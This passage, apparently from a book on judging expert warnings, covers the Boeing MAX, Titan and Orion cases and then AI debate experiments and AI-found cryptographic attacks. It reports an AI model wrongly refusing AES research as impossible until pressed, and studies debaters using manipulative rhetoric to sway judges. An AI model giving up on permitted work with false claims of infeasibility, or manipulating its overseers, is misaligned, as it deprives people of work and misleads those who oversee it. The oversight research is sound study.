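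The committee wrote in its heading for this episode that Teal approved MCAS "Without Fully Understanding It". That is accurate, but it could apply to almost any chief engineer and almost any part, because nobody can know every system on an airliner in detail. Teal said in his defense that he had always known a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. That knowledge should have led him to ask what could cause one. It would have been enough to ask how many sensors MCAS depended on and what it would do if one of them was wrong. He lacked information that he was well placed to get and had the training to understand.

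Commercial goals also affected what information people passed on. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, and Teal had listed MCAS among the risks to that goal in May 2013. The minutes of a meeting that spring record a worry that emphasizing that MCAS was new could mean more certification work and pilot training. The group decided to keep using the name internally but to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the speed trim system, which already adjusted the stabilizer on older 737s. An authorized representative agreed. Nothing in the minutes suggests that anyone there thought MCAS was dangerous, but the extra scrutiny they were trying to avoid might have shown them that it was.

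### How the FAA came to depend on Boeing

The FAA delegates much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees because it does not have enough specialists to check every part of an airliner, and because those employees know a new design best. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing.

The FAA had intended to approve the crucial MCAS documents itself. In April 2015 it reserved the right to approve the stabilizer's safety analysis, but in December 2016 it accepted a version and delegated further approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the safety analysis of the flight control computer, which contained MCAS, because some information needed correcting, but at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. It certified the MAX two months later.

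When a regulator delegates safety reviews to a manufacturer, it should keep the new and dangerous parts of a design for its own experts, but it learns which parts those are largely from the manufacturer. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA gave MCAS little attention because Boeing had presented it as a modification of an existing system that would activate only under limited conditions. FAA staff produced 88 "issue papers" on matters in the MAX's design that needed special attention, but none was specifically about MCAS.

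Boeing denies hiding anything. It told the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee that its employees had repeatedly identified MCAS by name to the FAA and foreign regulators and had expressly called it new. It also said it had told the FAA about the extension of MCAS to low speeds, and that FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. The committee accepts that Boeing did not conceal MCAS but thinks the company deliberately played it down.

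JATR's account is less accusing and probably more useful. JATR found that the FAA "was not completely unaware of MCAS", but that the information was fragmented and went to groups that did not talk to each other. Boeing had not updated its certification plans, or some of the documents it submitted under them, to describe the low-speed version. JATR believes that if FAA specialists had seen all the details, they would likely have demanded an issue paper, which would likely have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. In a draft review after the first crash, the FAA judged that an independent reader could not have understood from Boeing's safety assessment how the whole system worked.

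According to both accounts, the FAA had people who could have evaluated MCAS, but they did not understand it because they never received a full description. Authorized representatives were supposed to make up for this by watching for problems inside Boeing on the FAA's behalf. The representative who asked about the single sensor did not tell the FAA, and the committee found that no rule specifically required it. An employee whose salary, colleagues and career are all at Boeing needs a strong reason to take a doubt to the regulator after several of those colleagues have said it is nothing to worry about.

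More expertise inside the FAA might not have been enough. In February 2019 FAA specialists rejected Boeing's removal of some lightning protection from the wings of another airliner, the 787, because they thought it raised the risk of igniting the fuel tanks. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers overruled the specialists a week later.

### The forecast of 15 more crashes

The MAX fleet grew from about 240 planes the day after Lion Air flight 610 crashed to 387 by the following March. The FAA and Boeing soon knew that a false sensor reading had set off MCAS. In early November both reminded pilots how to handle a runaway stabilizer, but neither mentioned MCAS. The FAA had deleted the name from a draft of its directive, and later explained that an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on November 10, after many had asked for more information.

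On December 3 FAA staff estimated the danger of leaving MCAS as it was. Their method multiplies how often a fault is likely to occur across the fleet by the chance that it causes a crash and by the number of people likely to die. They assumed that the fleet would reach 4,800 planes and that one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly. Even with the November directive in force, they forecast more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the fleet's 30-year life, or about one crash every two years.

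The FAA nevertheless kept the MAX flying, because it expected Boeing to fix MCAS by July 2019 and trusted pilots to cope until then. This was less reckless than the forecast of 15 crashes suggests, because most of those crashes were expected later, when the fleet would be much larger. If all 4,800 planes flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single plane. About 350 planes flying for the seven months until July would total roughly 200 such years. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance of another MAX crash before the fix was therefore about 2%.

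Almost everything depended on the one crew in 100. The forecast rises in proportion to it:

| Share of crews that fail to recover | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 0.2 |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 1.1 |

These figures are rough. If the average fleet over the 30 years were half as large, for instance, the numbers in the last column would double. Still, a regulator could defend waiting for the software if they believed the first row, but not if they believed the last.

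The evidence already suggested that more than one crew in 100 would fail to handle an MCAS malfunction. If the rate were only one in 100, there was about a 2% chance that at least one of Boeing's two test pilots would react too slowly, and about a 2% chance that at least one of the two Lion Air crews would fail. The Lion Air crew that survived also had help from a third pilot. The FAA could reply that the Lion Air crews flew before its directive reminded pilots what to do, and it apparently did not know about Boeing's test. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the Air Force, told the committee that the directive was clearly insufficient because it gave pilots a long list of symptoms without explaining MCAS or requiring any training.

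The FAA could have checked its assumption by putting ordinary airline crews in a simulator with a false sensor reading and all the alarms. If one crew in five would fail, a trial with 20 crews would have had about a 99% chance of revealing at least one failure. Officials could have ordered this trial without understanding the software. On January 30, 2019, Boeing was still arguing that MCAS did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety" and that pilots should only have to read about it. The FAA agreed to evaluate that proposal in simulators on March 13, but the Ethiopian plane crashed on March 10.

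A review board in the FAA's Seattle office saw the forecast on December 11. The FAA refused to tell the committee who else knew about it. Ali Bahrami, the agency's head of aviation safety, said he was not familiar with the details. In a February briefing, he had described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". When staff asked him whether the single sensor and the other discoveries were serious warning signs, he said no, because the cockpit's design relied on pilots to intervene. The forecast may therefore never have reached the person best placed to act on it, though his answer suggests he would have accepted its main assumption.

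After the second crash the FAA waited three more days to ground the plane. On March 12 its acting head, Dan Elwell, announced that the agency's review "provides no basis to order grounding the aircraft". By then China, Britain, France, Germany, Australia and others had grounded it. They had no better data than the FAA but had put the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep flying. The FAA's own forecast had put the chance of another MCAS crash so soon at about 1%, so a second crash shortly after takeoff strongly suggested that the forecast was too low, even before anyone knew the cause. On March 13 Boeing showed Bahrami that the two flight paths matched. It also showed him a part from the wreckage indicating that the wing flaps had been up, and MCAS activates only when they are. He walked to Elwell's office and said they needed to ground the fleet.

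### The 2020 law

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high reading. The next month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Several of its provisions correspond closely to what went wrong:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA how any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command works and how it can fail.
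- The FAA must review a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before it delegates findings on critical systems that depend on them.
- The FAA must approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and managers face penalties for interfering with that work.

Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers, and in 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority to certify on its behalf for three years. An expert panel required by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made the employees who do this work more independent, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff rankings. The law also required a modern crew-alerting system on any airliner certified after December 2022, but that month Congress exempted the two versions of the MAX not yet certified in return for other safety improvements, including a better check on angle-of-attack data.

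The duty to disclose would have given the FAA's specialists a description of MCAS, but it covers only what a manufacturer knows. In June 2016 a Boeing engineer believed that MCAS would shut down if its sensor failed, and a company that shared this belief could have reported it to the FAA in good faith. The rule on assumptions about pilots might have done more, because it requires the FAA to ask why anyone expects pilots to respond within four seconds. If the FAA had asked this in 2012, it would have learned of a simulator test in which one of two pilots had taken more than ten seconds.

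## 2018 to 2026: the Titan submersible and the Orion heat shield

Boeing at least had a regulator that could question it. OceanGate, an American company that took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, never registered its submersible, the Titan, with any country or had it inspected. On June 18, 2023, the Titan imploded about 3,350 meters down, killing all five people aboard, including the pilot, OceanGate's chief executive Stockton Rush. Specialists had warned Rush about the Titan five years earlier, and in 2022 sensors on its hull had recorded signs of damage.

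During the same years, NASA was arguing with outside experts about the heat shield on its Orion capsule. In April 2026, NASA flew four astronauts around the Moon in Orion over the objections of a former astronaut, and they landed safely.

### The warnings of 2018

The Titan's occupants sat inside a carbon-fiber cylinder with a titanium dome at each end. In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, gave Rush an inspection report on the first hull of this kind. It described "very visible signs of delamination and porosity" in pieces cut from the ends of the cylinder, meaning that the layers were separating and had holes. Lochridge later compared the pieces to Swiss cheese.

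OceanGate fired him within days. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, but dropped the complaint after the company sued him. The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) found that neither the OSHA investigator nor the responsible Coast Guard officer could recall any contact between their agencies about the case. The Coast Guard's own *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) called this a missed opportunity for the government to step in early.

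Members of the Marine Technology Society's submarine committee also drafted a letter to Rush that year, which dozens of people in the industry signed. They expressed "unanimous concern" that his experimental approach could have results ranging "from minor to catastrophic". They urged him to follow the rules of a classification society, a private body that reviews a vessel's design, watches the critical tests and inspects it regularly. The Marine Technology Society never formally sent the letter, but one signatory testified that Rush received it and told him classification was "too expensive" and "not doable".

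OceanGate argued in 2019 that classification could not ensure safety, because it did not check how a crew operated a vessel from day to day. That was a good reason to do more than classification required, but not to skip it. OceanGate also had no recognized standard to follow for carbon-fiber submersible hulls, though classification societies had a procedure for new technology. The nine other submersibles known to be capable of reaching 4,000 meters had each been reviewed by a classification society or met a military standard.

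Rush heard these warnings and understood them. In a conversation that he recorded, he told Lochridge he could see the concerns went to "the very fundamental level". Money influenced him too, since his first director of engineering remembered him as "extremely pressured for funding". But Rush piloted the Titan, so he probably believed it was safe. His willingness to risk his life was evidence that he was sincere, as LeMessurier's willingness to risk his career had been, but neither was much evidence that the engineering was right.

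The 2018 warnings were about a hull that never went to the Titanic. People aboard heard cracking on several dives in 2019, and then an employee noticed a hairline crack. The crack had started from a separation between layers, the kind of defect Lochridge had reported. The director of engineering told Rush that the hull was "done" and refused to approve that summer's expedition. OceanGate soon dismissed the director, but it also canceled the expedition and scrapped the hull after more tests.

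Lochridge therefore did not predict the 2023 implosion, which happened to a second hull, but his method might have helped prevent it. NTSB investigators examined pieces trimmed from the second hull's cylinder during construction and found wrinkles, pores and gaps in the glue. The largest gaps were at the two boundaries between layers where the hull later came apart. OceanGate could have sent those pieces to an outside laboratory in 2021.

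### An alarm set for a different hull

OceanGate tested two one-third-scale models for the second hull in 2020. One imploded at a pressure equivalent to 2,800 meters, short of the Titanic's depth of about 3,840 meters. The company stopped the other test at 2,500 meters, when sensors showed the model was about to fail. OceanGate blamed wrinkles in the carbon fiber and changed its method. It built the full-size cylinder as five one-inch layers, each cured and then glued to the next, but never tested a model made this way. The finished hull passed a pressure test equivalent to 4,200 meters, and it reached the Titanic 13 times in 2021 and 2022.

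Nobody knew how many dives the hull could survive. OceanGate's staff considered ultrasonic inspection impractical because the wall was thick, and a coating hid the outer surface. They relied instead on eight acoustic sensors to detect tiny cracks and 16 strain gauges to measure how much the hull deformed. If the acoustic sensors picked up 30 cracking sounds in a dive, the pilot saw a yellow warning. At 50, the warning turned red and the pilot was supposed to abort. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169*, OceanGate was counting on this system to give enough notice for the Titan to surface.

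Rush had some reason to trust the sensors, which had given good warning on the second scale model. But OceanGate had taken the alarm levels from the cracked first hull and the scale models, none of which had glued layers like the new hull. The company was therefore using the alarm levels outside their validated range, as NASA had used the Crater equation for Columbia's foam. The Titan also needed about two and a half hours to surface from the Titanic. On its last dive, the crew sent a routine message about dropping weights, and the hull imploded seven seconds later.

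### The bang on dive 80

On July 15, 2022, at the end of the Titan's 80th dive, people inside it and in a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. According to the BBC, Rush said the submersible had shifted in its frame. The sensor data showed a burst of sound and a sudden jump in some of the strain readings at about that time. Rush looked at the data and told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." The Titan made three more deep dives that month.

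The evidence of damage was in the strain readings from those three dives. Strain is the fraction by which a material stretches or shrinks. In a sound hull it is proportional to the water pressure, and so to depth:

strain = k × depth,

where k is a constant for each gauge. If an engineer plots strain against depth, every dive should give the same straight line, however fast the submersible descends. The NTSB drew this graph after the accident. Up to dive 80 the lines were straight. On dives 81, 82 and 83, some of them were curved in roughly the first 500 meters and straight below that. The NTSB's explanation is that layers of the wall had separated. Near the surface the loose layers deformed differently from one another, but at greater depths they behaved much like an intact wall.

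OceanGate had the same numbers but plotted strain against time, next to a second curve for depth. The shape of the strain curve depends on how fast the Titan descended, so two dives look different even if the hull has not changed. A small bend near the surface is easy to miss. Plotting strain against depth is a standard method in materials engineering and would have required no new measurements.

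The instruments detected the change, but OceanGate's staff did not know what a dangerous reading looked like. They expected a failing hull to become gradually noisier, as the earlier hulls had, until it set off the alarm and they knew to retire it. After dive 80 the sensors still picked up some sounds, but never enough to set off an alert.

An alarm's silence is reassuring only if the alarm would probably have sounded for a damaged hull. Suppose Rush thought there was a 30% chance that the bang meant damage, and that the alarm never went off for a sound hull. If it detected 90% of damaged hulls, a dive without an alert should have lowered his estimate to about 4%. If it detected only 10% of them, his estimate should have fallen only to about 28%. OceanGate had never tested a glued hull to destruction, so it could not know which detection rate was closer to the truth.

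Almost any materials engineer could have read the strain data, but by 2022 OceanGate had few people likely to do so. Its director of engineering was a software engineer who had worked on the acoustic system. After he left in 2023, another software engineer became the most senior person in the department. Lochridge and the first director of engineering, who had both objected to the first hull, had been gone for years. The Coast Guard concluded that firings of senior staff had discouraged others from raising safety concerns. It also blamed OceanGate for relying too heavily on the monitoring system and then failing to analyze the data properly.

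The curved lines did not show that the Titan was about to implode. The submersible reached the Titanic safely on dives 81 and 82, and the readings did not get worse between them. The NTSB thinks something else weakened the hull further before June 2023, though it could not establish what. OceanGate had left the Titan outdoors in Newfoundland for much of the winter, when water in the hull could have frozen and expanded, and had then towed it about 2,900 miles across open ocean. The NTSB still concluded that the company should have retired the hull immediately after dive 80. That conclusion holds even without hindsight, because the hull had changed, nobody at OceanGate could explain why, and the company had no practical way to inspect it.

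Rush therefore showed poor judgment as well as poor understanding when he decided to dive again. Even without understanding strain, he could have sent the data to an outside engineer or asked his staff what a separated layer would look like on their graphs. His customers were even less able to evaluate the risk, because OceanGate told those on the 2022 expedition that the hull had moved in its cradle.

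### Why Orion's heat shield lost material

In late 2022 Orion flew around the Moon without a crew on a test flight called Artemis I. Its heat shield was made of Avcoat, a material designed to char and wear away slowly as the capsule reentered the atmosphere. Engineers later found that large chunks of charred Avcoat had unexpectedly broken off. The blog The Silicon Graybeard (2026) notes that the public did not see pictures of the damage for nearly a year and a half, until NASA's inspector general published some in May 2024. The inspector general's report, *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), also described unexpected melting in the bolts that separate two parts of the spacecraft.

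NASA had kept flying the shuttle despite eroded O-rings and falling foam, but it did not fly Orion again while it looked for the cause of the heat shield damage. In January 2024 it postponed the first crewed flight, Artemis II, from the end of that year to September 2025, partly because of the heat shield, according to The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024). The flight later slipped to 2026.

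Engineers heated blocks of Avcoat in a test chamber and concluded that the material had cracked because it was not porous enough to let out the gas that built up inside it. They attributed much of the problem to the capsule's "skip" re-entry, in which Orion dipped into the atmosphere, rose again and then made its final descent. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* reports some evidence for this account from the heat shield itself, whose more permeable parts had not lost char in the same way as the less permeable ones.

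NASA decided to keep the Artemis II heat shield as it was and change the re-entry. According to Starlust's *Artemis II heat shield vs Artemis I* (2026), the capsule would cover about 1,700 nautical miles on its way down instead of 2,300, so it would spend less time in the conditions that had caused the cracking. An outside team also reviewed NASA's investigation.

This plan depended heavily on NASA having found the right cause. Charles Camarda, a former shuttle astronaut and NASA research scientist of two decades, did not trust its analysis and campaigned against flying a crew. "We could have solved this problem way back when," he said, according to AccuWeather. Another critic, Pope, told Scientific American that the mission would probably succeed but put the risk of a heat-shield failure between one in five and one in 50. The critics' simplest objection was that NASA had neither changed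 the material nor tried it again on an uncrewed flight.

### The meeting of January 8

Jared Isaacman became NASA's administrator in December 2025. He was an entrepreneur who had flown in space privately, not a heat-shield engineer. Within weeks he invited Camarda and Danny Olivas, another former astronaut with relevant expertise, to NASA headquarters to meet the chair of the independent review and the engineers who had investigated the heat shield. He also invited two reporters. One of them, Eric Berger, described the meeting in *Is Orion's heat shield really safe*.

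Isaacman opened the meeting by announcing that he accepted the decision to fly. The meeting lasted more than three hours, and he attended much of it. He hoped that access to NASA's experts would ease the critics' concerns, according to Berger's account, quoted in Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions*. Camarda had expected a technical debate, and in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* he complained that he was not allowed to present his own case.

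The two accounts agree on the main point, that the meeting was held to explain a decision, not to reconsider it. Camarda still got a better hearing than Boisjoly or Rocha, since the head of the agency knew that he disagreed and roughly why. But Isaacman gave up most of the benefit of Goldman's test of who can answer whose objections, because the test works best if both experts make their full case before the novice decides.

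jatan.space's *Moon Monday #257* reports that NASA's engineers had also studied what would happen if large chunks of Avcoat came off down to the composite base. Such an analysis is especially valuable when experts disagree about a cause, because it examines whether the crew would survive even if the favored explanation were wrong. Behind the Black's author, who had strongly opposed flying a crew, wrote that Berger's report had eased his fears somewhat.

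If Pope's lowest figure was right, and another test flight or a new heat shield would have removed the danger, NASA should have waited unless the delay was at least 2% as bad as losing the capsule and its crew. If the true risk was one in 10,000, even a fairly short delay might not have been worthwhile. Isaacman had to settle on one of these estimates, or a figure between them, based largely on his engineers' explanation.

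### What a single success can show

Artemis II splashed down on April 10, 2026, with all four astronauts safe. Reid Wiseman, the commander, saw "a little bit of char loss" near the edge of the heat shield. WRTV's *After splashdown, NASA pushes back on heat shield concerns spreading online* reports that Isaacman predicted pictures would show a "stark difference" from Artemis I. In its initial assessment, NASA (2026) called the char loss minimal. In September an article reprinted on the German page *Raumfahrt* (2026) reported that the heat shield had performed "really well" and that independent safety officials praised changes NASA's leaders had made. On October 15 NASA (2026) announced that further analysis had confirmed that the heat shield performed as expected.

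The landing alone is very weak evidence that Camarda and Pope were wrong, and concluding from it that they were would be hindsight bias. Suppose that before the flight someone considered two views equally likely. On NASA's view, the chance of a heat-shield disaster was practically zero, and on the critics' view, it was the figure in the first column.

| Risk per flight on the critics' view | Chance of a safe landing if they are right | Probability that they are right after one safe landing | Safe landings needed to bring this below 5% |
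|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 80% | 44% | 14 |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 47% | 28 |
| 1 in 50 | 98% | 49.5% | 146 |

A safe landing was almost as likely if the risk was one in 50 as if there was no risk, so it should hardly change anyone's mind about the heat shield. NASA will not fly Orion 146 times with this heat shield, so counting safe landings will never settle how risky it is.

The Titan had a longer record of success, but it was still misleading. If each dive had carried a one-in-ten risk of disaster, OceanGate would still have had about a 25% chance of completing its 13 trips to the Titanic. Past successes are also a guide to future risk only if the risk stays the same. That may be roughly true of Orion, which gets a new heat shield for each flight, but the Titan used the same hull every time, and each dive could weaken it.

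The condition of the heat shield is much better evidence for NASA's explanation than the landing is. The explanation implied that a shorter re-entry would cause much less cracking. Suppose there was a 90% chance of minimal char loss if the explanation was right, and a 40% chance if it was wrong. Someone who began with even odds should then raise the probability that NASA was right to about 69%. The landing alone, at a supposed risk of one in 50, would raise it only to 50.5%. The 40% is a guess, and a critic could argue for a higher number, since a shorter re-entry might be gentler on the heat shield for reasons unrelated to trapped gas. The flight also did not test whether this Avcoat could survive the original skip re-entry.

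Measurements of how close the heat shield came to failing would be better still. Engineers can compare the thickness of the remaining Avcoat and the temperatures beneath it with their predictions, most convincingly if they wrote those down before the flight. A wide margin on one flight does not rule out a much narrower one on the next, as Feynman pointed out about the O-rings. To find out how much the margin varies, engineers would need to test many blocks of different permeability on the ground, in conditions harsher than any planned re-entry, until some failed.

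## 2018 to 2026: how well people judge expert claims made by AI

Jared Isaacman had to choose between NASA's engineers and their critics without being able to check the analysis of Orion's heat shield himself. Researchers have run experiments that put people in a similar position, with AI systems as the experts. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do, as in Goldman's problem of a novice facing two experts. In a consultancy, one AI argues for a single answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it, much like a decision-maker with only one adviser.

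Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than people. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute, so that an honest debater would tend to win even if the judge could never have found the answer alone. Early experiments had mixed results, according to the review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a long text. In 2023, debate worked better than consultancy, but the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In a 2024 study that removed this advantage and used AI models as judges, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer unaided. The situation of the agency with the engineered microbe is closer to the 2024 setup, because its scientists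 can read everything the AI wrote.

### Can debate correct a false belief?

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair, on ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well. One topic was mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant. Each debater made three arguments of up to 100 words. The consultant argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

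The 507 human judges were not experts in these subjects, and each took part in only one session. The researchers first asked the judges what they believed about the topic in general and balanced the groups so that about half began with a false belief. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for example, is likely to accept a false statement that US policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. The judges then chose between the two specific statements, saw the debate or questioned the consultant, and chose again. This design keeps the judges' prior knowledge from being mistaken for an effect of the debate and tests whether debate can change the mind of someone who starts out wrong.

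| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Single judges improved by a statistically significant amount after a debate, but the gain is less impressive than it looks because they started well below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages match 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. With so few judges, a rough 95% interval for the final score runs from 47% to 67%, so they may have done no better than guessing.

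The comparison with consultancy is also uncertain. Judges in the consultancy group started 10 points higher than those in the debate group and finished about 9 points lower. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the final scores runs from 6 points in favor of consultancy to 24 points in favor of debate. The experiment gives good evidence that debate helped people who started out wrong, and weaker evidence that it beats a single adviser. Consultancy made the judges more confident without making them more accurate, which is the most worrying result for anyone with one adviser.

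Voting worked better than discussion. The researchers calculated the votes from answers they had already collected. Discussion after a debate hardly changed judges' accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Judges' confidence after a debate was also informative. Answers given with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of all answers.

These scores would be low for someone deciding whether to heed a warning. Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of being dangerous before the debate, and judges are equally accurate about dangerous and safe plans. If one judge decides after a debate that the plan is dangerous, the odds of danger rise by a factor of 57.6 ÷ 42.4, or about 1.4, which brings the probability to 1.4%. A weighted vote for danger would bring it to 1.9%. If canceling the plan costs 2% of what the disaster would cost, neither verdict justifies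 canceling. A verdict that was right 75% of the time would justify it, because it would raise the probability to 2.9%.

A real warning could be easier to judge than the statements in this experiment, because an AI that warns only when it has found a danger gives evidence by warning at all. The researchers told the model which side to argue, so its willingness to argue was not evidence for that side. A real warning could also be harder to judge, because the debates were short and were difficult because the facts were unfamiliar, not because the reasoning was long. The judges also knew that exactly one of the two statements was true, while a decision-maker has to start by guessing how common danger is. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them.

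An overseer might instead ask a weaker AI to judge the debate. Carro and colleagues tried this and found no reliable benefit. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Adding more judges did not help either. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer during discussion 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer 8.6% of the time. Panels that mixed models and assigned them different personalities did better. Their minority judges abandoned correct answers 11.1% of the time and wrong answers 27.8% of the time. Copies of one model tend to share its errors, so their agreement adds little evidence, as Goldman's formula implies.

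### Rhetoric and detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) used four detective stories with known culprits to measure how much style can help a debater who is losing on the facts. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both debaters had the same facts, and the researchers told them not to invent any. The judges did not read the story and had to rely on six speeches, three from each side.

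The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches with one of four techniques:

- Anchoring uses people's tendency to stay close to the first information they hear.
- Verbosity makes the speeches longer and adds another supporting reason.
- Fallacies are errors of logic, such as offering a false choice between two options.
- Jargon makes an argument sound technical or legal without adding substance.

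The rewritten speeches sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes the innocent suspect. Among 369 participants, the techniques moved verdicts toward the side those speeches argued for by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). If a case would otherwise split judges evenly, about 59% would choose that side.

The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant alone, because far fewer people saw each technique. The verbosity result is hard to interpret, since some judges may have responded sensibly to the extra reason. Liu and colleagues had also screened the speeches on six AI models, keeping a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one model's verdict toward the manipulated side and none away from it. The 8.6 points therefore describe the effect of manipulations that had already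 worked on an AI, not of average bad rhetoric. However, nobody tailored the manipulations to individual judges, which a capable AI might be able to do.

Judges' accuracy varied even more with speaking order. They were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But the order never changed within a story, so this compares two stories with two others, and the culprits in the first two may have been easier to identify.

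Only 30% of the participants correctly said afterward which side had used a manipulative style. Those who did had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the manipulation may have protected them, or they may have called a side manipulative because they had already rejected it.

The participants who cited physical evidence for their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive or opportunity. This is a correlation, and better judges may simply be more likely to look for physical evidence. The result fits the Madoff case, in which the SEC's lawyers would have learned more by counting shares than by judging whose account of the trading sounded better.

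### The attack on HAWK

In cryptography, the study of codes and secure communication, people can sometimes test an AI's claim by running a program. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, which could break most of the signature schemes now in use. After 18 months of evaluation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, advanced HAWK and eight other schemes to the third round of its selection process in May 2026 (NIST, *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

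In July Anthropic published an attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours of work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the number of steps needed to recover a secret key from the smallest version of HAWK at 2³⁸. Experts had expected 2⁶⁴, about 67 million times as many. The Anthropic researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave it advice on managing the project.

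The researcher could still check the main claim, because the attack runs from start to finish. Anyone with the program can create a key, run the attack and see whether it recovers the key. This check takes little effort, like the one that would have exposed Madoff, and the person running it doesn't need to understand the mathematics.

However, the check covers only the small version. Larger HAWK keys remain impractical to attack, so nobody can confirm by experiment that they have lost half their strength. That part of the warning depends on a mathematical argument, which HAWK's designers were best able to judge. Anthropic sent them the attack in June and published it on July 28. According to The Hacker News (2026), the designers withdrew HAWK the next day, after confirming that the attack roughly halved the size of the hardest computation an attacker would need. The withdrawal came about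 17 hours after the public announcement, according to a Qtonic Quantum newsletter (2026), but the designers had known about the attack for weeks.

The AI was only slightly ahead of these experts. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Another researcher, Daan van Gent, thought his own work had been missing only one modest step. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) adds that a human reached similar results later the same week. The designers could also act on the warning with little disruption to anyone else, because nobody had yet deployed HAWK. Doubling the size of its keys would have restored its strength but removed the efficiency that made it attractive.

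### A week to find, a month to check

Mythos Preview also sped up the best known attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study versions with fewer rounds to learn how strong the full cipher is. The model made the attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack is still far from practical, because the attacker would first need the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice.

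Because nobody can run the attack, people have to check it by following the argument. The model found it in about a week. Two Anthropic researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, and they had to learn much of the relevant cryptography first. Anthropic expects human checking to become a bottleneck in the field. The researchers could take a month because the result threatens no working system, whereas the managers at Thiokol had one evening to evaluate the warning about Challenger.

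Before it found the attack, the model at first refused to work on the problem, wrongly telling its supervisors that further progress on AES was impossible. After one unsuccessful run it reported that "there's nothing easy to find". The researcher told it that models tended to give up on such problems and needed prompting, and over the next few days sent several more messages asking for original, publishable research. None of the messages contained a new fact about AES. During the HAWK project, one copy of the model rejected the central idea as infeasible before another copy made it work.

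Anthropic was right to overrule the model, since the worst likely outcome was a larger computing bill and any success could be tested afterward. But the episode suggests that persistence alone can change an AI's pessimistic assessment. An overseer who dislikes a warning could press an AI until it gives a more convenient answer, as NASA's managers pressed Thiokol. One research project is not enough to show how often this happens, or how often models fail to mention a problem at all.

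### What a proof checker settles

Some claims that nobody can test by experiment can still be checked by computer. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published AI-generated results about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Hard lattice problems underlie NIST's main standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. The most prominent result was a new quantum attack on some of these problems. Anthropic published the proofs in a form that Lean, a proof checker, had verified.

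A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms by fixed rules. If it accepts the proof, the theorem is true as stated, and nobody has to follow the AI's argument or trust the AI. The microbe agency has no comparable tool for checking its four hundred pages.

People still have to read the theorem, even if they skip the proof. If one of its formal definitions differs slightly from the usual meaning, the theorem can be true but not mean what people think it means. They also have to decide what the theorem implies for the systems they use, and this took most of the expert judgment in November.

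The theorem describes how the cost of the attack grows with n, one measure of a lattice's size. With a second measure, the rank, held fixed, the cost grows roughly as

2^(c × (log₂ n)²),

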